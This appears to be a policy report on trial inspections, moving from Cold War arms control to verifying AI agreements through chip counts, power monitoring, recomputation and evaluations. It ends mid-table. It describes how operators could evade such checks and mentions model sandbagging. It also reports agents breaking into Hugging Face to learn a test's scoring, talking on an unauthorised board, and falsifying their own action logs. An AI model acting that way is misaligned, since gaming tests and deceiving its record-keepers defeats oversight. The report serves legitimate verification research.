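The political scientist Andrew Kydd, in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), explains how a state can show good faith to a rival that has reason to doubt it. A state that plans to cheat will say the same things as an honest one, so a convincing signal has to be a step that an honest state can accept but a cheat would find too damaging. Kydd's main example is Mikhail Gorbachev, who accepted unequal missile cuts and withdrew troops from Afghanistan and Eastern Europe.

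Spending money on a trial is little evidence of a government's honesty, because a dishonest government can pay as easily as an honest one. Granting access can be a better signal, but only if it is riskier for a government that is cheating. A tour of a site that the host has chosen and prepared is about as easy for a dishonest host as for an honest one. An invitation to visit any site on short notice is much more dangerous for a host with something to hide.

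For Kydd, a trial can reveal what kind of government the host is. But Coe and Vaynman argue that good enough monitoring makes trust in the other government unnecessary, because each side would catch the other cheating. The nuclear testing protocol fits Coe and Vaynman's view better, since American officials expected Soviet visitors to spy and agreed to admit them anyway.

Trust can also go too far. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), which is sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington is reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the arms control process. Officials who have staked their reputations on a friendly trial could well feel the same reluctance.

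### How much should one clean inspection count?

Bayes' theorem shows how much a single trial should change an observer's confidence that the host is complying with the rule. Suppose the observer starts at 50%, and an honest host passes the inspection 95% of the time, failing otherwise because of mistakes in its records or false readings. Suppose also that a cheating host can pass 60% of the time if it chooses the site, but only 20% of the time if the inspector chooses.

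Since the observer starts out thinking the host is equally likely to be honest or dishonest, the chance that a host who passes is honest equals the pass rate for honest hosts divided by the sum of the pass rates for honest and dishonest hosts.

- Host chooses the site: 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.60) = 61%.
- Inspector chooses the site: 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.20) = 83%.

The same clean result raises belief by 11 percentage points after the first kind of inspection and by 33 after the second. A committed sceptic who starts at 10% moves less, to 15% after the first and 35% after the second, and would probably still vote against a treaty.

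Repeating an easy inspection adds much less confidence than the first visit, because a cheat that has learned to prepare one clean site can usually prepare another. Three clean results at sites chosen by the host would raise confidence that it is complying from 50% to 80%, but only if a cheat had an independent 40% chance of failing each inspection.

The pass rates are assumptions, and no government has measured them. France's staged diversion at a chemical plant was one of the few attempts to test whether inspectors would catch a cheat. Passing an inspection is weak evidence of compliance when cheats pass almost as often as honest states, as the biological visits show. If a weapons laboratory looks so much like a vaccine laboratory that a cheat passes 80% of the time, a pass raises belief that the state is complying only from 50% to 54%, even when inspectors can choose sites freely.

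### Which trials worked?

| Trial | Rule at the time | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| JVE, 1988 | 150 kt limit, signed in 1974 | TTBT in force, 1990 |
| START trial measures, from 1989 | Main ceilings and warhead numbers agreed | START in force, 1994 |
| IAEA field trials, from 1993 | Members already had to declare all nuclear material | Additional Protocol approved, 1997 |
| National chemical trial inspections, from 1988 | Aim agreed, definitions still in draft | CWC in force, 1997 |
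| Wyoming exchange, 1989–94 | Same draft | Inspections cut from 15 to 5 |
| Black Sea measurements, 1989 | No agreed limit | Political declarations only |
| Biological site visits, 1993–94 | Ban in force, but it depended on purpose | Visits stopped |
| Practice visits for the biological protocol, 1990s | Same ban | Draft rejected, 2001 |
| Trilateral Initiative, 1996–2002 | No duty to submit material | Never used |

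The three trials at the top of the table each had an agreed rule that a measurement could test: whether an explosion exceeded 150 kt, whether a missile carried more warheads than permitted, or whether a site had traces of undeclared enriched uranium. All three led to the legal instrument their organisers wanted. A rule alone was not enough, because the ban on biological weapons predated most of the trials and visitors still could not tell a violation from permitted work.

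The two agreements signed in Wyoming make the best comparison because the same ministers signed both on the same day, so both started with about the same general goodwill between the governments. The START measures supported limits that the negotiators had largely settled, while the chemical exchange depended on definitions that were still changing and declarations that might have been incomplete. But missiles are also easier to count than chemicals, and Russia's quarrel over its former weapons factories had no equivalent in START.

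Of the other six, only the chemical trial inspections led to a treaty, even though delegates were still drafting the rule. This was perhaps because the Conference on Disarmament could write each lesson into the treaty text. Many countries also hosted the inspections, so one reluctant government could not stop them. However, the trials did not prepare inspectors to find agents like Novichok.

A trial also seems more likely to lead to a working treaty if the visitors have some choice of what to inspect and if it finishes while negotiators can still use the results. The second phase of the Wyoming exchange did not finish in time. The governments also have to want the limit. The Black Sea measurements and the Trilateral Initiative both produced working instruments that nobody was obliged to use.

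Nine cases cannot prove much of this. Four led to an agreement in force or open for adoption, including all three with a measurable rule. If such a rule made no difference, that pattern would arise by chance about once in 21 times. The evidence is weaker than this figure suggests, because the condition was chosen after looking at the outcomes. The cases are also far from independent, since the United States took part in almost all of them and most of the successes date from the end of the Cold War. Governments probably hold trials mainly when they already expect to agree, and a host that did badly has little reason to publish a report.

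## What could a trial inspection of an AI facility measure?

The earlier trials worked best when a measurement could settle whether someone had kept the rule. The instruction "inspect a data centre" is too vague for that, because an inspector who walks past rows of servers learns only that the owner has them. The two sides first have to agree on claims that inspectors could disprove by counting, taking instrument readings or repeating a calculation.

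Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, divide the problem into declared and undeclared uses of compute. For declared uses, inspectors check that the owner produced its models as it says and that the models have the required properties. For undeclared uses, they check that the known data centres did nothing else and that nobody has a hidden one. Visiting a declared site cannot rule out a hidden data centre, just as the Wyoming inspections could not rule out an eighth Russian storage site. The rest comes down to five claims:

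- The site holds a stated number of chips of a stated type.
- The chips only serve finished models, meaning that they run them to answer users, and do not train new ones.
- A training run used no more than a stated amount of compute.
- The model now running is the one the owner declared.
- That model passed the agreed tests.

### How many chips are there?

The simplest method needs no new technology. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose that the owner declares its chips, and that inspectors then visit, count them and install cameras to make sure none leave. In MIRI's *Summary*, a plain-language version from March 2026, the inspectors also examine chips for tampering and audit the site's security. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks powerful AI built under current conditions would most likely kill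 everyone. It therefore has a stake in showing that governments could verify a halt.)

The inspectors learn the number and type of chips, the layout of the building and something about its security. The type determines how fast each chip can work. The inspectors don't need access to any model.

Seals can keep a count valid between visits. Ansari argues in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) that equipment for checking compliance with AI rules should be tamper-evident, so that interference leaves a trace, because completely tamper-proof equipment is unrealistic. He compares this to the IAEA's standard for nuclear sites.

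An inspector can also direct a live video tour from abroad. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates this as relatively established but relatively invasive. The paper covers American limits on chip sales and presents checks on exported chips as a chance to test methods for wider AI agreements.

Chips could help report their own location. A chip replies to a server at a known place, and because no signal travels faster than light, the delay limits how far away the chip can be. A round trip of 10 milliseconds means the chip is within 1,500 km of the server. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. However, an attacker who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its replies.

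None of these measurements would find chips that the owner never declared. Scher and Thiergart would therefore track chips from the factory onwards instead of searching for secret data centres. Ansari reports that fewer than two dozen plants could make advanced chips in 2023, so tracking chips is probably easier than tracking chemicals, which thousands of plants can make.

### Are the chips training a model?

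In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together and then exchange results, repeating this cycle about once a second. They draw more power while calculating than while exchanging results. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, look for this rhythm in a whole facility's electricity supply.

1. The inspectors attach their own meter to the supply. It has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second.
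2. Software divides five minutes of readings into overlapping pieces of 16 seconds and measures how strongly the power varies at each frequency.
3. It looks for one strong frequency that drifts slowly from piece to piece, because a real run speeds up and slows down as equipment heats up or degrades.
4. It reports training if the signal is stronger than in 99% of recordings made without a large training run.

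In simulations, this method caught at least 96% of training runs that the operator was not trying to hide. A false-alarm rate of 1% means about three false alarms a day, because a day contains 288 five-minute recordings. Kimpson, Baker and Graham therefore combined each day's recordings into a single test, which gave three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days. Against the most effective disguise they tried, this test caught 87% of runs within a day. In a small experiment, training with this disguise needed 93% more compute to reach the same result.

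The main weakness is that Kimpson, Baker and Graham used simulated data and had no measurements from a real facility with many chips. The method also detects a regular cycle, which does not prove that a site is training a model, because some kinds of serving, some non-AI programs and the chips' own power controls produce similar cycles. Inspectors would learn how much electricity the site uses and when, which a company may consider sensitive, but they would not see the model.

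A sensor on an individual chip gives a more detailed signal. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe to the power cable of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of current. He first recorded the chip idling and serving a model, then had software flag anything that looked different, so the software needed no examples of forbidden work. It detected all 188 hidden training episodes that Kimpson scored, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

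That false-alarm rate is low for one chip, but 10,000 chips with a sensor each would produce about 1,100 false alarms an hour. Inspectors would have to combine the signals or ignore brief alarms. The experiment's model was also tiny by current standards, with 168 million parameters.

Kimpson's most useful result for a trial is that inspectors can notice some flaws in the initial recordings but not others. If the recordings leave out some permitted work, the monitor raises constant alarms, so the inspectors can see that something is wrong. But if the operator secretly trains a model while the inspectors are recording, the monitor can later miss training without any sign of failure. The US government had a similar problem in 1988, when it calibrated its seismic method partly with yields the Soviet Union had reported.

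Inspectors can run a positive control by openly training a model to see whether the monitor flags the training. A working monitor flagged all of it, while one that had failed silently flagged 0.17%. This check is incomplete, because one kind of contaminated recording left the monitor able to detect open training but not hidden training. Inspectors should therefore control what runs on the chip while they make the first recordings.

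Other researchers train classifiers on labelled examples of permitted and forbidden work. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), Kimpson reports that a classifier was 97% accurate on families of models it had not seen. Some forms of disguise reduced its accuracy, but a second test largely restored it. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart expected power readings to be hard to use against a determined state unless inspectors first got temporary access to the operator's code. Kimpson's results, which come from only one chip, support the idea that early access helps.

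### What can the network show?

Chips that train together exchange far more data than chips that answer text questions. Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting the connections between groups of chips. For example, 128 chips could have fast links to each other but share an outside link that can send answers to users and is too slow for efficient training with other groups. Inspectors would check the cables and equipment without needing to see any code. But researchers are learning to train over slow connections, which weakens this approach. Ansari reports that start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds.

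Inspectors could also record fingerprints of the data that passes through the network. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes doing this where a data centre connects to the outside world. A fingerprint, or hash, is a short code calculated from a file, and changing the file changes the code. Inspectors can keep the codes without keeping the data, and later use them to check whether the operator has produced the original records. This makes the records harder to rewrite afterwards, but it does not show whether the work was allowed.

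### How much compute did a run use?

Governments already use compute as a threshold for regulation. The European Union's AI Act places extra obligations on providers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Ansari points out that regulators still rely on companies' own compute figures.

An inspector who knows the chips can estimate the compute independently:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

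Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that the run actually achieves. Suppose 10,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, train a model for 90 days at 40% utilisation. Ninety days is 7.776 million seconds, so:

10,000 × 10^15 × 0.40 × 7,776,000 = 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP

An inspector can count the chips and the days fairly easily, but utilisation is harder to establish. If the inspector knows only that utilisation was between 30% and 50%, the estimated total compute ranges from 2.3 × 10^25 to 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP.

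| Utilisation | Training compute |
|---|---|
| 13% | 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 30% | 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 40% | 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 50% | 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 100% | 7.8 × 10^25 FLOP |

The utilisation range of 30% to 50% corresponds to an uncertainty factor of about 1.3, the factor claimed for CORRTEX. Whether this uncertainty matters depends on the limit. The run exceeds the European threshold at any utilisation above 13%, so a rough estimate would be enough. Even at 100%, it could not have reached 10^26 FLOP, the reporting threshold in a since-revoked US executive order. Only a limit near 3 × 10^25 FLOP would require a precise utilisation figure.

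The other terms can also cause errors. A chip's peak speed depends on the number format it uses. The older Nvidia A100 performs 312 trillion operations a second in one common format and 624 trillion in a less precise one, so choosing the wrong format would double or halve the estimate. A rule also has to specify whether it counts every operation the chips perform or only those the training method requires, since chips sometimes repeat work.

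Chips already contain counters that could measure utilisation. Ansari considers them the weakest option against a dishonest owner, because they were designed for finding faults and software can access them. An external power meter avoids this problem, but it measures energy instead of operations, and the energy per operation varies. Seismic estimates of a bomb's yield have a similar problem, because the strength of the signal depends on the surrounding rock.

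In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated how much hidden work a power reading could fail to rule out, as a fraction of what the chips could do at full speed in the declared number format. Based on measurements of A100 chips, the worst-case limit was 1.16, and one way of running the chips hid at least 0.41. With the strictest extra checks considered, including repeating the declared work under observed conditions, the limit fell to 0.059.

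In the example of 10,000 chips, full capacity over 90 days is 7.8 × 10^25 FLOP. If the same fractions applied there:

- 1.16 would leave room for 9.0 × 10^25 FLOP of hidden work.
- 0.41 would leave room for 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP, slightly more than the declared run itself.
- 0.059 would leave room for 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP, less than half the European threshold.

A power meter alone is therefore a poor measure of total compute, although power meters may be good at detecting training. Even with the strictest checks, three such sites working together could hide a run above the European threshold.

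### Did the declared work really run?

All these limits assume that the operator ran the work it declared, which a power meter cannot confirm. Recomputation can test this by re-running a sample of the work. Scher and Thiergart describe the general approach, and Ansari summarises earlier designs that use saved copies of the model.

1. During training, the operator regularly saves the model weights and records which data it used in between. It gives the inspectors a hash of each saved copy, so it cannot substitute another copy later.
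2. After the run, the inspectors choose a stretch between two saved copies.
3. The operator sends the first copy, the data and the code for that stretch to a data centre that both sides trust.
4. Computers there repeat the stretch and compare the result with the second saved copy.
5. The inspectors learn only whether the two match.

The inspectors can then add up the chip-hours the operator has accounted for. The 10,000 chips provide 21.6 million chip-hours over 90 days. If the operator has verified records for 21 million of them, the remaining 600,000 would be enough for about 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP at 40% utilisation, less than a tenth of the European threshold.

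The inspectors would check only a sample of the records, so some false ones could remain. If 300 randomly chosen records all match, the inspectors can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all the records are false. If every record covers the same amount of work, up to 210,000 chip-hours could still be falsely recorded.

Repeating the work could be slow. A data centre with 100 similar chips would need almost 17 hours to repeat ten minutes of work by 10,000 chips, even if it had enough memory for the model. Two honest runs may also differ slightly because of small variations in how the chips carry out the calculation. The parties would have to agree on a tolerance, as chemical inspectors did for weighing errors, and a dishonest operator might try to exploit that tolerance. Baker and colleagues' list of unsolved problems includes detecting code and data designed to pass such checks falsely.

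*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, proposes a shared data centre, along with special-purpose verification hardware in the data centres it would check. Both sides would have to trust the shared centre, just as they would have to trust the Trilateral Initiative's information barrier. Scher and Thiergart call this kind of shared infrastructure "a tall order".

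### Is it the same model, and did it pass?

Hashes can also identify a model, but it is hard to make sure that the hash comes from the weights the operator is using. Scher and Thiergart suggest using a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that runs only approved code and hides its memory even from the machine's owner.

For a test, both sides would approve the code and the operator would load its model. The processor would release only the score and the hash of the weights, so the inspectors would never see the weights themselves. When the model later serves users, another protected processor would calculate the hash again. If the two hashes match, the operator has not submitted a weaker model for the test.

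An exact hash may be too strict because even slight retraining changes it, so the rule has to specify when an altered model needs a new test. The hardware also rules out checking a full training run of a leading model this way, because the protected mode on Nvidia's H100 chip does not yet support work spread across several chips, according to Ansari.

The last claim is the weakest, even if the hardware works perfectly. Inspectors could confirm that a particular model got a particular score, but the score may be a poor predictor of how the model will behave. MIRI wrote in 2026 that AI capabilities were still outpacing evaluators' ability to test them. Harack and colleagues list sandbagging, in which a model does worse on a test than it could, as an open problem.

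### How ready are the methods?

| Claim | Main method | What inspectors learn | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | Visit, count, cameras and seals | Number, type and layout | Scher and Thiergart: could start immediately |
| No training | Power sensors | Power use and its pattern | Ansari: usable with a cooperative host, more engineering needed against evasion |
| Compute used | Chip count, power readings and recomputation | Running time, energy use and whether the samples match | Ansari: proof of training needs research and development |
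| Same model | Hash from a protected processor | Hash of the weights | Ansari: needs research and development |
| Passed tests | Agreed tests on a protected processor | Score | Scher and Thiergart: basic versions likely soon, but the science of testing is immature |

These ratings are expert judgements, based largely on reviews of other people's work, and some are already becoming outdated. In April 2026, Ansari wrote that nobody had published false-alarm rates for detecting training from power use. By November, Kimpson had published them for one real chip.

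Harack and colleagues think governments could not yet verify rules on the work done in data centres, but probably could after five years of serious effort. Ansari similarly finds that the methods an international treaty needs most are the least developed. A trial can start sooner than a treaty because it has a willing host and can use harmless models.

### A trial on the 1988 pattern

Baker and colleagues call for pilot programmes and for red teaming, in which a group deliberately tries to defeat the checks. A trial modelled on the JVE could do both. It would use two methods, power sensors and recomputation, at two sites, one chosen by each side. It should also fix the worst flaw in the JVE, which had no known true yield to compare the measurements against.

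1. **Agree on the questions.** For each session, the teams must say whether the chips are training a model and how much compute they use. Both sides decide beforehand what counts as an error.
2. **Set aside a small cluster.** The inspectors count and seal the chips and install their own sensors. The cluster runs only openly available models and data, so there are no secret weights to steal.
3. **Record permitted work.** A neutral referee controls the chips during the first recordings and includes some open training as a positive control.
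4. **Run secret workloads.** The referee draws up a random list of training, serving and idle sessions and gives both sides a hash of it. The referee also falsifies some of the activity records to test recomputation.
5. **Report separately.** The visitors and the host each send in their results for both methods before they see the list or each other's answers.
6. **Open the list and publish.** The hash shows that nobody has changed the list. Both sides publish every miss and false alarm, along with the errors in their compute estimates.
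7. **Repeat at the other site.** The host and visitors swap roles. In a later round, each side supplies some disguised workloads for the other to find.

It is much easier to bring a known test case to the other side's site with AI than with nuclear devices, where this proved unacceptable. Visitors can bring an openly published model without revealing anything. They can also use the model's size and the amount of data it processes to make a good independent calculation of the compute that training requires.

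Using a small cluster protects secrets, but a method that works on 100 chips running a public model may fail on 10,000 chips running a private one. The host also chooses the site, so a good result would be stronger evidence about the instruments than about the host's honesty.

### How much would 20 runs prove?

If the sensors detect training in all 20 of the training sessions at one site, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence. A method that misses a share m of training runs has a (1 − m)^20 chance of missing none in 20, and that chance falls to 5% when m is about 14%. A method that misses one run in ten would detect all 20 about 12% of the time.

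| Training sessions with no misses | Highest miss rate still possible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 40 | 7% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

If both sites have 20 perfect sessions, combining the results gives the figure for 40 sessions, but only if the method works equally well at both sites. One miss in 20 sessions would raise the upper limit to about 22%.

Extra sessions are much easier to add with computers than with nuclear explosions. Run back to back at an hour each, 300 training sessions and 300 other sessions would take 25 days, well under the eleven weeks of the Soviet monitoring visit for HOYA.

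But repeating the same session many times does not test new conditions. Kimpson's 188 detections without a miss all took place on one chip in one day, with training hidden in the same general way. They would imply a miss rate below 2% only if the episodes were a random sample of everything an operator might do. A trial should therefore vary the models, chips and ways of hiding training, and report the results for each separately.

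### Is there anything to measure?

Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, doubt that nuclear verification carries over to AI. Nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that trained experts can check independently. For example, inspectors under the treaty on intermediate-range missiles used neutron readings to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz write that AI systems "lack analogous verification methods capable of detecting potential harmful outcomes before they manifest". Research into how models work internally has not yet produced evidence that experts would generally accept.

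No instrument measures how dangerous a model is, and a test score is only a partial substitute. But arms control did not measure danger directly either. The 150 kt limit applied to the energy of an explosion, and a warhead below the limit could still destroy a city. An AI rule could likewise limit compute, or require that the model in use be the one the parties tested. Inspectors can check both without agreeing on how risky the model is.

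Compute is a less stable guide than yield, though, because better training methods let developers get more capable models from the same number of operations. Ansari also describes ways to improve a model that a limit on training compute would miss, such as spending more compute when the model answers questions. A compute limit would therefore need regular revision, and a trial of the measuring method would not show what the limit should be.

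## What have voluntary AI trials shown so far?

By early December 2026, companies, nonprofits and government institutes had held several exercises that resemble verification trials. None involved rival states inspecting each other or let inspectors choose the site. Most examined a model or a company's safety practices. Two small firms are developing trials of the compute checks a treaty would need, but their accounts don't include results from the main tests.

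### Testing a model without seeing it

An outside tester wants to keep its questions secret, because a company that has seen them could train its model to answer them, and the company wants to keep its model's weights secret. In 2024 OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, tried to keep both secret by running a test on a protected processor in Microsoft's cloud. The test used questions from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, and a model from Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models.

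Each side first uploaded a fake version of its material so that someone could write the test code without seeing the real thing. Both sides approved the code before it ran. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that.

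Nothing in the test was secret. The model was GPT-2, which OpenAI had published years earlier, and the questions were five rows from a public biology dataset. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, nevertheless describes the code as running "against private data from multiple organizations" and thinks the approach "could be applied at scale today". OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, however, acknowledges that the pilot used public material and missed its central goal, for two organisations to protect real secrets this way.

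In 2026, Google let outsiders test one of its commercial models, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, on a protected processor. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced the tests on 27 August. AVERI, an AI auditing research institute, used unreleased questions from the benchmark organisation MLCommons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own questions, designed to draw harmful content out of the model in a Singaporean context.

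The technical details support a weaker claim than the announcement's promise that Google cannot see the questions. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains that a company may hide parts of its code if software confirms that the hidden parts use only approved functions, none of which can send data out. AVERI went ahead knowing that it could not have all the code checked, because Google's model depended on proprietary components that the engineers could not replace within the project. Google also owned the cloud and ran the service that confirmed which software the processor was running. An evaluator who suspected Google of wanting its questions would still have had to trust Google to some extent.

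Trask and colleagues give no scores, so readers cannot tell whether secret questions produced worse results than published ones. They describe no attempt to break the protection and no check that the weights on the processor were the ones Google serves to the public. Half of the 30 authors list a Google affiliation, and the rest come from other organisations in the project. The partners confirm that the test took place, but the report includes no outside assessment of how secure it was.

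Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, tried a more thorough test, in which auditors observe a model's internal activity as well as its answers. It ran GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, on eight Nvidia H200 chips in protected mode. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) reports that the protection added 33–38% to the running time, compared with 5–7% in ordinary use. Most of the extra delay came from the way the auditing software has to run the model.

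The figures come from Tinfoil, which supplied the platform and, in its account, doesn't name any developer that took part with secret weights. But the test spread protected work across several chips, which Ansari had said was impossible on the closely related H100.

### Prototypes for checking compute

Amodo Design, a hardware engineering firm, is building a recomputation system on a rack of H200 chips, with devices that tap the network traffic. The firm's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes the pilot as work in progress and gives no results.

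The firm has published results for a supporting technique. Recomputation can confirm the work an operator declares, but the operator might also be working on other data held in memory. To rule this out, an inspector can make the operator fill the memory with numbers that take a long time to calculate. The inspector then requests a random selection of them and allows too little time to recalculate them. An operator that had kept other data in memory would be missing some of the numbers.

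Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* estimates, from measurements on H200 hardware, that wiping one unit of a newer Nvidia system, the GB200, would take about 43 minutes, or about 24 hours if its disks are included. In the firm's own test, a disk advertised at 4,000 megabytes a second slowed to an average of about 160, and filling one terabyte took more than an hour and a half.

A small part of the memory can't be wiped because it holds the software that does the wiping. Amodo Design expects to keep this part below 1 gigabyte. At two bytes per weight, 1 gigabyte could hold a model with about 500 million parameters, which is far smaller than GLM-5.1. The firm has already corrected its wipe times once because the first version left out part of a security requirement, which is a good reason for another team to repeat the work.

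The start-up Lucid Computing has designed a tougher test. Its *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes an agreement with an unnamed government-funded research institute. Lucid will install its equipment on two servers, each with eight H100 chips, while the servers carry on with their normal work. The equipment is supposed to establish where the chips are, what kind of work they do and which model they have loaded.

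The institute will then try to defeat it. Its staff can falsify power readings, open hidden network channels, swap the chips that store low-level software or tamper with the hardware directly. They write their own test plan, which Lucid does not review in advance. Before testing begins, the two sides have to agree on how to publish the results, including any failures. Under a treaty, the host would be the one with a reason to cheat, so it makes sense for the host to do the cheating in this trial, as the managers did in the French chemical trial.

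One target is to estimate compute from power use to within 10%. That target applies to standard benchmarks, so errors might be much larger if an operator disguised its work. Lucid has given itself 18 months and concedes that its design is "not a treaty-grade verification stack", partly because nobody knows how to extend it from 16 chips to 100,000. Amodo Design says the testbed is already operating, but it presents the two firms' projects together and is hardly an independent source. Neither firm reports the result of an attack.

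Outside researchers may eventually be able to check such claims themselves. Lucid Computing's *AI Infrastructure Field Guide* offers them free use of a cabinet at a data centre in Sunnyvale, California, if they commit to publishing what they find. The offer does not guarantee any AI chips.

### Government tests before release

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. According to an HPCwire article republished by PixelMind AI, the companies will let CAISI test their most capable models before release, including versions with some safeguards removed. CAISI may run the tests in classified settings, in which case the public may never see some of the results.

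UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes similar voluntary work with Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic reports daily contact with the American and British institutes during critical phases. These are the participants' own descriptions, but UK AISI also publishes findings. In tests of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, it found continued improvement on hacking puzzles and significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks.

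Such tests show that a government can find out what an unreleased model can do without taking the weights away. They are not verification in the strict sense, because there is no agreed rule to check. Companies also decide which models to submit, so an institute could test every model it receives and know nothing about one that a company withheld.

In November 2024 the American, British and Singaporean national institutes also led a joint test of Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights Meta had already published. The test let them compare their methods, but no company had to give them special access.

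Testing can also reveal information about the tester. In April 2026 UK AISI reported running OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, in a closed environment on its research platform. Despite precautions, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its operators was and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research. A government testing a rival's model would have to worry about similar leaks.

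### METR's investigation at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking a cybersecurity test. OpenAI invited METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, to investigate on its premises. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI.

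They had expected to stay for two. OpenAI invited them back twice, first to answer questions about how it had assembled the data and then to supply a more complete set. They ended up with more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board, though OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of these agents joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test's automatic scoring worked.

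OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered and excluded its own inquiry, its planned fixes, and a later breach of its infrastructure. It could also remove non-public information from the report, and it capped verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning at 30. METR says that, except where the report notes otherwise, nothing OpenAI removed was important to METR's conclusions. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

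The volume of material was also a problem. To read every transcript in six days, each of the three investigators would have had to finish about 72 very long ones a day and do nothing else. They gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

About 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated were also partly false, because agents had disguised some of their actions so that the record showed one command when they had run another. The cases were all small, and OpenAI had not ordered the deception. An inspector at an AI facility would therefore need records that neither the operator nor the AI can alter.

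METR admits that it wrote the report knowing that companies might stop inviting outsiders after an incident, though it stands by its conclusions. An inspectorate with a legal right of entry would have less reason to worry about losing access. According to The Decoder, METR also wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved in future incidents and analyse their training data.

### Evaluators inside the companies

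METR's access had grown in steps before that. METR relied on internal documents, written answers and interviews for its 2025 review of an Anthropic risk report. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it non-public information for a joint assessment. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concludes that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", but not ones that would have been very hard to stop.

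Two other exercises tested safeguards by attacking them. A METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents. Later, one employee from METR and one from Redwood did the same at OpenAI. METR reported in March and October 2026 that both exercises found new weaknesses. Apart from the Hugging Face inquiry, these are probably the most informative company trials, because the outsiders were looking for failures and found some.

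In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, and Anthropic committed to doing so. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same on 12 September. On 29 September Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the signatories pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators.

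Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report, gives the terms:

- Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams.
- They may not see customer data, legally privileged information or the model architecture.
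- Anthropic cannot veto their findings on risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrow redactions, which METR may challenge in public without revealing what it removed.

Other evaluators have weaker terms than METR. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Reuters had reported earlier that week that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish, so METR may have had to bargain hard for its terms.

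Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station permanently in large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Unlike a bank, which does not choose its examiners, Anthropic chose METR and could presumably end the arrangement.

A company also has to trust the evaluator's security. In August, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key it used to access public models and later probed its systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

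On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire. OpenAI says this meets its commitment under the Accord. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, finds that claim plausible and praises the choice of assessors, but argues that the plan falls short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. If he is right, a company can satisfy the Accord by giving assessors much less access than Anthropic has given METR.

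Few results were available by early December. METR published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, on 20 October and 5 November, but did not attribute the reviews to the embedded team in its summaries. OpenAI's assessors had barely started.

### Who inspected whom?

| Inspector | Host | What the host opened | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
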